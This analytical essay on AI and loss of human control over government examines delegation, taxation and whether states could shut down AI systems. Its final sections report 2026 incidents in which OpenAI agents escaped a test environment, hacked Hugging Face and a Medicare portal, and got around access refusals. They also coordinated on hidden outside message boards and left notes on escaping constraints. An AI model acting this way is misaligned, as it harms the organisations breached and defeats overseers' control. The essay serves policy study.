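Jedlička (August 2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people are far too passive in these gradual scenarios. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. In their account, every feedback loop speeds up the decline. But workers have resisted new machines before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the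 1830s. Jedlička thinks that today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise, because many are skilled professionals.

He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, with its stronger labour protection, may absorb the shock better than the United States. His central idea is a "social singularity", a break in politics that occurs because people expect superintelligence and act before it arrives. Their actions might then prevent it from arriving.

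The complaint is fair as a criticism of the forecast, since a transition without strikes, riots or new parties would be very unusual. It is a weaker objection to the mechanism, because resistance succeeds or fails for the reasons in the worked example. Hollywood's writers were able to win limits on AI in 2023, after a 148-day strike, because the studios still needed them. The Luddites lost to a government that made machine-breaking a capital crime and sent some 12,000 troops against them. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, and that a ruler who suppresses an uprising may come out stronger.

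The disagreement is then mostly about timing. People can resist most effectively before AI replaces them, but that may also be when they feel the least need to. Kulveit and colleagues use economic modelling to sketch a path where wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion. Jedlička's best answer is that people act on expectations, so they need not wait for their wages to fall. But people have expected climate change for decades and have acted slowly.

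Countries taking different paths would help only if the more cautious ones could compete with the rest. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the strongest economies. A cautious country might then have to copy its rivals or depend on them.

### Taxing AI

If AI income replaces wages, governments will want to tax it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. Companies already bill customers by the token, and they would owe a percentage of each sale to the customer's country. Greece or Argentina would therefore earn revenue from models that run in American data centres.

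They use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show why governments might need such a tax. The most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of output, is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks as tax rates rise. If ε is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, and workers receive 60% of income, the ceiling is 46% of output. If workers' share falls to 10%, the ceiling falls to 9.5%, less than a third of what OECD countries now collect from all taxes.

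Collecting a token tax would be hard. Providers could under-report tokens, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to count them independently. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. They concede that the first two methods are not yet reliable. A company that ran a freely available model on its own machines could escape the count. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services.

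Taxing computation instead of tokens would be easier to audit, but revenue would halve whenever engineers found a way to produce the same text with half the computation. The token tax, however, would apply only to final consumers and not to sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. A bank that bought AI to replace its clerks would apparently pay nothing, even though this kind of use shrinks the tax base.

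Suppose governments solved all this and collected plenty of money. Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI revenue as a stopgap, but they say it could also make the state's position worse. A government that lives on AI income and hands some of it out no longer relies on its people's work, while they rely on its payments. In the worked example, the tax makes the concession easier to afford but does not increase how much people can withhold. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. Acting early would help get the law passed, but a later government could still keep the tax and cut the payments.

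A state that taxes final consumers still depends on people a little, because they could stop buying. That dependence matters less if the money they spend comes from the government.

Alaska has made such payments since 1982, as a yearly dividend to residents from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Residents had nothing to withhold in return, but they could vote, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising the full amount. Taxing AI therefore looks like a sensible way to replace lost revenue, but a poor substitute for elections that a government cannot risk cancelling.

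### Who gains what people lose

In the worked example, the ruler gains because he keeps the 20 he would once have had to concede. AI systems do the work and carry the weapons, but the example assumes they obey. Whether a small group could seize the government is a separate question.

The ruler now depends on AI systems instead of people's work. Anyone who can withhold the systems' work, and would be hard to replace or coerce, can demand concessions from him, as workers could when he needed them. If he rents the systems from a company, its directors can do this. If he owns the data centres and his own staff can retrain the models, perhaps nobody can. The AI systems themselves would have this power only if they could refuse work for reasons of their own and he could not easily retrain or replace them. Present-day models do refuse some requests, but largely because their developers trained them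 to, so these refusals are mainly evidence of the developers' power.

Kulveit and colleagues think that much power could still pass to AI systems in practice, because the systems' work would become too fast and complex for people to oversee. They also think that people could lose their influence through competition, even if no person or machine set out to take it. For AI systems to hold the power, the ruler would also have to lose control of them, and he would not lose it just because he no longer needs his people.

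## How decisions pass to AI systems inside government

Even if AI systems obey a ruler, he could lose control of them by approving decisions he can no longer judge. The same could happen to a minister in any government that uses AI.

### A model of the rubber stamp

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how decisions pass from one person to another. A superior has the right to choose between several projects, and a subordinate advises her. At first all the projects look alike, and some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Both can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

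If the superior knows, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser knows, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts it because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither knows, nothing happens. The adviser's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose the superior is a minister and the adviser is an AI system that finds the facts in 95% of cases, so e is 0.95.

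| Chance that the minister can judge (E) | Minister's own choice prevails | AI system's choice prevails | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The minister has the same legal powers in every row. In the bottom row she could still overrule any recommendation, but she would nearly always be guessing.

How much she loses depends on how well the option the system ranks highest suits her. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence, or α. If her own best option is worth B to her, that option is worth αB on average, and her expected gain, not counting the effort she puts in, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. With α at 0.9, a fall in E from 0.6 to 0.05 reduces her gain only from 94% of B to 86%. With α at 0.3, the same fall in E cuts her gain from 71% of B to 32%.

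The formula also shows why good advice weakens oversight. The benefit of raising E is proportional to 1 − eα, so a busy minister gains less by checking advice when the advice is better. With α at 0.9, 1 − eα is 0.55 for an adviser who finds the facts half the time, but only about 0.15 for the AI system. But the minister also learns α by checking. If she checks less and an update moves the system's choices away from what she wants, she may keep trusting it because of its old record.

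Aghion and Tirole also argue that people put less effort into finding things out if their superior is likely to overrule them, which is a reason to leave subordinates alone. This hardly applies to software, so a government could check its AI systems much more strictly than it checks its officials without the same loss of effort.

### Speed, volume and complexity

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that give subordinates real authority, and AI is likely to increase both. A benefits officer who receives 20 files in a seven-hour day has 21 minutes for each. If an AI system prepares 400 recommendations a day for her to sign, she has about one minute for each.

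Urgency can leave no time to check even a single decision. In one of Aghion and Tirole's examples, company directors who don't get involved until the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft returning from Iraq as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

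Complexity makes it harder to learn anything useful. If a recommendation depends on patterns in ten million tax records, an official can read the summary but can't repeat the analysis. Giving her another hour would raise E very little unless she also had independent experts or software of her own.

### How often officials follow automated advice

Officials do not seem to trust algorithms blindly. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm in wrongly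 accusing families of benefit fraud.

Field studies also show officials using their own judgement. Kosuke Imai and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), randomly varied whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk score before deciding on bail. The score had little overall effect on the decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, so their E was fairly high.

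From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues. Some clerks lacked the time to consider the profile, some feared trouble with their superiors, and some thought the software was objective. The reasons they gave suggest that many were not really checking. The low rate of changes does not by itself prove that clerks let errors through, since they would also change few profiles if the software were usually right.

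All these tools were crude by 2026 standards. They produced a score or a category, whereas a language model can also write a persuasive case for its recommendation. Officials have less reason to check better advice, so the older studies may understate how often they would defer now.

### Evidence from private conversations

The largest study of people giving up their judgement to an AI system is about private life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

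A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion. The potential for distorted actions is severe if a user hands over many decisions in several areas of life. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

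Signs that disempowerment had actually happened were rarer still, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. One such sign was a user sending a message written by the AI and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably minimums, because people seldom return to tell a chatbot they regret taking its advice. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

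The study is weak evidence about government. Officials work with colleagues, follow rules and face appeals, and their decisions mostly affect other people's lives. The study was led by one company's researchers, covered only that company's product, and examined each conversation in isolation. Its definition of disempowerment also fits government poorly, because it does not count deference alone. An official who signed every sound recommendation without reading it might have accurate beliefs and act in line with her values, but she would have no real authority.

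Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If officials also prefer the systems that make the most decisions for them, a ministry that chooses software based on staff satisfaction will tend to lower E.

### What governments delegate now

The best-known case is Albania's AI "minister", Diella, which Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. He argued that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins". The government gave no details of how people would oversee the system.

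The state had actually delegated much less. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents from the government's website, e-Albania. Albania's information-society agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human kept the formal authority. It is unclear whether Diella has ever chosen the winner of a tender.

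In Diella's first year, the actress Anila Bisha, who had lent it her face and voice, sued for €1 million, saying she had agreed only to the website assistant. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case proceed, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). By September 2026 the agency that built Diella was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, had already alleged that the project was a cover for embezzlement. Later in September, Rama told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)).

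The investigation suggests a complication in applying the model, because the adviser with real authority need not be the software. If Diella did award tenders, whoever wrote its instructions and selected its data could steer contracts to a friend, and the result would look impartial.

A US inventory begun in 2023 listed more than 1,000 government uses of AI, according to *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). Most gathered or simplified data, or made predictions to support an official's decision. None was an agent that completed varied and complex tasks on its own, though the paper predates the agents of 2026.

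Even simple automation can change whom the state pursues, because the limits of the software can in effect set policy. The US tax service has software that opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. It selects them because their tax returns are simple enough for its rules. Bullock and colleagues think this partly explains why claimants face so many audits, which disproportionately affect Black single mothers.

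Good advice can also have little effect. Bullock and colleagues cite a field trial in which software identified fake firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the results, so its response was slow and inconsistent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a decision takes effect as soon as someone makes it, but real officials can ignore or delay it, which slows the transfer of authority to AI even when nobody is checking the advice.

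### An overbearing state or an absent one

Bullock and colleagues ask what would happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They start from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where state and society are both strong and hold each other in check. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state that suppresses society a "despotic Leviathan" and one too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan".

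AGI could push a country out of the corridor by making the state either too strong or too weak. It could let the state watch every camera feed continuously and punish every minor offence. In 2022, for example, an American regulator made Tesla recall software that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs, although human drivers often do the same at empty junctions. But if citizens, companies and criminals adopted AGI faster than the government did, they could hide money in structures too complex for tax officials to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce more activity than the state could monitor.

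Bullock and colleagues describe three channels through which AGI would change government:

- **Decisions inside agencies.** If AGI did most tasks better and more cheaply, good administration would seem to require handing them over, with officials as supervisors. Tax audits could then take account of individual circumstances and reach the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI system as they would a person, and a model that many agencies share could repeat the same harmful decision in all of them.
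- **The structure of agencies.** Software has already moved some work from "street-level" officials, who meet the public and use their judgement, to "system-level" bureaucracies with few such officials and centralised decisions. With AGI, an entire agency could be one system that runs copies of itself as needed. It might coordinate its work extremely well, but a handful of people could control it.
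- **Democratic input.** A citizen might have a "digital twin", an AI model of her political views that answers consultations or votes on her behalf. Elected representatives might then mainly oversee the AI system that collects these views. Bullock and colleagues worry about whether the twins would be accurate, whether someone could manipulate them, and whether people would lose the dignity of taking part.

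Under one proposal, an AI twin that represented a citizen's interests in 99% of cases would be a reasonable proxy when she lacked time or knowledge. That may be true for one citizen, but if millions of twins ran on the same model, their errors might all favour the same party, and a shift of one vote in a hundred can decide a close election.

The corridor theory helps distinguish a stronger state from a weaker one, but it covers only two parties, state and society. If officials and citizens both approved whatever similar AI systems recommended, the two could look well balanced while neither decided very much. Bullock and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI could manipulate the machinery of government to extend its own influence, a danger that lies outside the contest between state and society.

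### Visible crises and slow losses

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments would be too busy with visible crises to notice and stop their own loss of control. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention would make short, dramatic problems seem more urgent than slow ones. Agencies would move analysts from long-term work to emergencies, and experts whose work kept being interrupted would leave. With fewer experts, agencies would delegate more to AI and become less able to judge what it did.

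Sahoo calls this loss of expertise a "capacity cascade". Below some threshold, an agency could rebuild its expertise only by taking money from crisis response and from AI systems that appeared to work well, which no sensible manager would do. The systems would keep applying the values people had given them years earlier, with nobody left who could revise those values. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to the threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people can formally contest decisions and rules reserve some attention for high-impact problems.

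Those numbers are derived only from the assumptions of a short workshop paper. But there is good evidence that politics rewards short-sightedness, even without AI. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although preparation saved far more money. Gradual loss of control to AI resembles a flood that a government has not prepared for, except that there might never be a day when it visibly begins.

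The claim that recovery becomes infeasible is weaker. When Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, it had not negotiated its own trade agreements for more than forty years. It hired and trained negotiators, brought in a New Zealander as its chief adviser on trade negotiations, and signed an agreement with Australia in December 2021. A state can evidently recover a lost skill if it has a strong reason to and people elsewhere still have the skill.

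Sahoo proposes protecting the budgets of bodies that work on prevention and requiring people to deliberate on certain important decisions themselves, even when this is inefficient. The second proposal resembles how aviation regulators encourage airline pilots to fly by hand regularly so that they can still do it when the autopilot fails.

### AI as a check on officials

AI can also raise E. A member of parliament with two assistants cannot read everything a ministry publishes, but an AI system can search it for contradictions and missing figures. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with many such proposals, including tools that check facts, turn official language into plain words, and record how a public body reached a decision so that citizens can trace the arguments. It mostly surveys what AI could do, and gives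 little evidence of how much AI has changed governments' behaviour.

In 2016 volunteers in Brazil built Rosie, a program that looks for suspicious expense claims by members of the lower house of congress. It flagged hundreds of claims, including meals that seemed impossibly expensive, and some members paid money back. The volunteers had no formal authority, so the results depended on embarrassing members and on whether the chamber chose to act.

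Courts can restrain automated systems too, even without AI of their own. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to identify possible welfare fraud. The judges ruled that the system was too opaque to justify its intrusion into private life, a conclusion they could reach without knowing how it scored each person.

A legislature also doesn't need to judge every case to control a policy. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a year and 1% of them are wrong. If auditors examine 400 at random, the chance that they find at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. The minister's E for an individual case could be close to zero while the auditors had good control of the system as a whole. This works only if the auditors can recognise an error. Sampling also does little for rare, very large decisions, such as whether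 to launch a missile, where even one error is unacceptable.

A checking system also has to be independent. If parliament and the ministry both rely on the same AI model, the checker may repeat the mistakes it is supposed to find. Parliament also has to be able to judge its own system's reports, or it will just approve them without scrutiny. Using two systems from different developers is safer because people can concentrate on the cases where the systems disagree, though both could still make the same mistakes.

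### When delegation becomes irreversible

A minister who never overrules an AI system may have lost control of it, or the system may be good. To help tell which, an agency could mix recommendations it knows to be wrong into the system's daily output, count how many its officials catch, and withdraw the rest before they take effect. If officials caught almost none, their approval would be a formality.

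Even that would not make the delegation irreversible, because the agency could retrain its staff. But it would have to restore human work in less time than the country could manage without the service. If a tax office needs three years to train inspectors but the government would run out of money in six months, the minister's right to switch the system off is of little use. Governments could measure both periods by running drills in which an office works without AI for a week and then for a month.

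Replacing the AI system with another would avoid some of this delay, but only if people could still define what the new one should do. A change in the law would be a good time to check whether they could. If parliament made a benefit more generous and decisions did not change accordingly, or nobody could tell whether they had, parliament would have lost real authority over the benefit.

Present-day delegation looks reversible. Poland stopped profiling the unemployed in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against the practice, and its job centres kept working. Reversal would be harder if many countries had delegated the same work to AI for a generation, because a government that wanted it back might find nobody, at home or abroad, who could do it.

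## Whether AI systems could act beyond the reach of states

A government that can no longer judge an AI system's work can still switch the system off if it can reach the computers the system runs on. An AI system would be an independent centre of power only if it could withstand an attempt to shut it down. To do that, it would need several things that people and companies supply today.

### What an AI system would need

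| Need | Who supplies it now | Where | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip designers such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, cloud companies | Chips from Taiwan, data centres mostly in the United States and China | The host state at once; the United States, Taiwan or the Netherlands slowly, by stopping new chips |
| Electricity | Power companies | Near the data centre | The host state |
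| Income | The owner, customers, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges | Mostly the owner's country | Any state with authority over the bank or exchange |
| Physical agents | Robot makers, hired people | Over half of new industrial robots go to China | The state where the robots or people are |
| Defence against seizure | Private guards, the host state's police and army | At the data centre | The host state, by withdrawing protection |
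| Coordination among copies | The developer's servers, outside websites, network operators | Wherever those servers stand | The owner of the server, or the state it stands in |

Large AI computers are concentrated in a few countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing performance in its sample was in the United States and 15% in China. The sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced ones to China.

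A state can stop an AI system at once by cutting its electricity, whereas a ban on new chips works slowly because existing chips keep running for years. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) puts the power needs of one rack of AI servers at 30 to 100 kilowatts, roughly what 25 to 80 American homes use on average. The racks also need liquid cooling, which many older data centres lack. A large AI system uses so much power that it is hard to hide from the power company.

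A government that wants to stop an AI system in another country has to persuade the host or use force. On 1 March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle report that the damage caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. The attacks show that a cheap drone can interrupt an expensive data centre, though they had nothing to do with runaway AI.

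An AI system can receive money through cryptocurrency without a bank. In 2024 Truth Terminal, a chatbot built by the researcher Andy Ayrey, received gifts of cryptocurrency worth more than a million dollars, but Ayrey controlled the wallet. A system that controlled its own wallet would still have to find people willing to sell it computing power without asking who the customer was.

Robots would be harder to obtain. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, 54% of them in China, but many are arms fixed to a factory floor. An AI system could hire people instead, but it would then depend on them, and they could refuse or go to the police.

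No AI system defends its own data centre today. An AI system's best protection might be the people who rely on it, because a government would hesitate to cut the power if hospitals and banks could not work without the system. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the law professor Scott Veitch (2025) compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks because they dared not let them fail. The comparison is good, but an AI system would have this protection only until people had a substitute for it.

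Copies of a model can already coordinate. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, which draws on investigations by OpenAI and METR, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up large problems and shared tools, and one agent issued about a tenth of the assignments. Most of this took place on OpenAI's servers, which the company could shut down. But agents also used an outside German wiki as a message board, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

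### If compute became cheap and common

If an AI system needed a large data centre, the American and Chinese governments could keep it out of most of the places where it could run, provided they both agreed to do so. A system that needed only one ordinary server could run almost anywhere.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the compute needed to run a model fell equally fast, which their study does not show, a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 55 in five years (60 months contain 7.5 halvings, and 10,000 / 2^7.5 is about 55). A university, a medium-sized company or a criminal gang could house that many.

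Anyone can download some capable AI models, and no government could now find and delete every copy. GLM-5.2 is one such model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff ran it on their own computers to analyse the July attack, after the commercial models they first used refused to process the material. The copies do nothing until someone runs them, however, and whoever does so chooses the task.

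Cheap compute would also help a runaway AI system's opponents. If the system had 55 chips, companies and governments would have millions of newer ones, probably running better models. The system might still survive for a long time and do serious damage, since an attacker needs to find only one badly protected target. Running a country's economy or holding its territory would take far more. The spread of compute therefore threatens a state's ability to remove an AI system sooner than its ability to govern.

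### Outside the distinction between legal and illegal

Veitch thinks that states face a deeper problem, because the law has no category for what autonomous AI does. He begins with what he calls "venture legalism", in which companies seek large, quick returns by using AI in ways that the law permits or that no court has yet ruled on. One example is copying books to train a model, and a court can decide whether that breaches copyright.

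A trained model may reason and act in ways its programmers did not specify. It is not a legal person, so a court cannot sensibly ask what it intended or hold it responsible, and the threat of punishment does not influence it. Veitch calls this "a-legality", the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl's term for behaviour that existing law cannot class as legal or illegal.

Veitch gives "machine sovereignty" as an example of where this leads. Botao Hu and colleagues use the term for AI agents that run on blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers, and that manage their own money and computing power. Veitch argues that states become less able to regulate such agents as the agents' sovereignty grows. He expects authoritarian governments to do no better than democracies, because authoritarian governments rely on fear and loyalty, which AI agents don't have.

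The horse is an awkward example for him. If a horse strays into a neighbour's field in England, the owner has to pay for the damage and the neighbour may detain the animal. Courts apply these rules without considering the horse's intent, and they could treat an AI agent the same way as long as it has an owner they can find.

Veitch is right that some sanctions fail. Prison and disgrace cannot deter a present-day AI agent, and neither can a fine, because the agent owns no money. But prison also stops a burglar from burgling while he is inside, even if it does not deter him, and switching off an AI system likewise stops it from acting. OpenAI (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, it deactivated and encrypted the research model that had carried out most of the attack and barred its researchers from using the model. A court could order the same, or the police could seize the computers.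 Copies are the main difficulty, because deleting one does not stop the others.

Sanctions against the owners and suppliers of AI systems still work. Courts can imprison executives, banks can freeze accounts, and governments can forbid cloud companies to serve a customer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026) reports that a legal advocacy group also sued the company under California's anti-hacking law. Hacking laws often require intent to break in, and OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended, which may leave a gap in the law. A legislature could close it by making owners liable regardless of intent, as English law does for straying horses.

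A program without an owner is a harder test of states' reach. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of blockchain programs that concealed where cryptocurrency had come from. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the programs that nobody could change any more, because nobody owned them and so they were not property. These programs come close to what Lindahl describes. But the law could still reach the developers. A Dutch court convicted one in 2024, and an American jury convicted another in 2025. Tornado Cash also needed very little computation, whereas a large AI model needs expensive chips that someone has to house and power.

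Veitch's argument therefore applies best to a small AI system that nobody owns, in a world where compute is cheap. It applies less well to the systems of 2026, and his claim about authoritarian states looks doubtful even in theory. A dictator who controls the power grid can cut off an AI agent's electricity without needing its loyalty or waiting for a judge.

He is more persuasive when he describes how the law shields powerful companies from blame. Görgen similarly criticizes the White House, which in September endorsed a pact that leaves AI companies to police themselves. But governments still have power over these companies, even when they choose not to use it.

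### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into computer systems. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test. Agents got out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, looking for the answers to the test. They ran their own programs on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of code, as Axios reported. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

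Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring, removed the agents and reported the attack to law enforcement, which is how the FBI learned of it. The attack was over by 13 July. People interviewed by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai for the Reuters article *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July. The two companies first spoke about it around 20 July. OpenAI says its security team also discovered the activity, and a spokeswoman said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

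OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop it. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call let the test continue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that agents had probed Hugging Face as early as 13 May, and that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found the traces months later. There is no evidence that this earlier probing led to a breach of the site itself.

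The Australian government learned of an intrusion after a much longer delay. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around access refusals and entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

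Documents that the government later tabled in parliament give the timing, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out:

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI had recorded the incident internally after reviewing old test runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tips from the public. This was 83 days after the break-in.
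- **11 September:** The agency's security staff found the email.
- **15 September:** They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learned of the incident.

Nobody in this account stopped the agent while it was inside. By the time officials closed the portal, they had found no evidence that anyone still had access. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he agreed the break-in might have stayed undiscovered without the email.

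The American cases were less serious. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website and tried and failed to get past its normal limits. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) describes the evidence, which researchers outside OpenAI found in public web archives. The researchers told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt. The department said it had seen no impact on its website or databases. OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own, though many requests carried a tag beginning with "oai".

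OpenAI did confirm two other incidents. In one, an agent used login details it had found online to collect public data from the Census Bureau, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. The Associated Press report in Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the login details to the Department of Education instead. In the other, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI told the agencies only in the weeks before the story broke in late September. It said none of these incidents was a breach.

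In the published accounts, private parties noticed all of these incidents before any government agency did. The information came from a victim, outside researchers or OpenAI itself. This is a serious weakness, because a state can use its power over electricity and owners only when it knows that something has happened and who is responsible. Faster reporting is possible, though. After a later intrusion in New South Wales, OpenAI alerted the state government within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time monitoring, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Even so, the government still depends on the owner to detect incidents and report them honestly.

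### Unauthorised action, independence and political power

The incidents show that AI agents can take unauthorised action against real organisations. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that nobody at OpenAI had told them to carry out. OpenAI's technical report, which CyberScoop quotes, calls the attack the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". In early July OpenAI shut down and rebuilt the server that the agents had been using as a message board, but they soon set up another board on it.

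Lasting independence would require a system to keep running after its owner tried to stop it, on computers the owner did not control. Three people told Satter and colleagues that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. That is worrying, but the agents still depended on models that OpenAI ran. OpenAI was able to deactivate the main one, and later paused the training of its latest models too. In simplified tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the best models of 2025 completed more than half of the tasks involved in copying themselves, but the institute thought such an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

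Nobody has reported a runaway copy, but some of the incidents went unnoticed for a long time, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence than it seems. In October OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records for other cases, at more than $500,000 a day, and had informed over 100 organisations. A small model running elsewhere could be much harder to find than a large one, which would probably leave some trace.

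None of the incidents shows political power. Agents entered Hugging Face to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent there "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. Those at the Department of Education were apparently trying to find out which of four states had the most school counsellors for each pupil who reported racial harassment. The agents issued no demands and did not try to make anyone obey them. Australia's government chose to take a website offline because of what an agent had done, but this did not benefit the agent.

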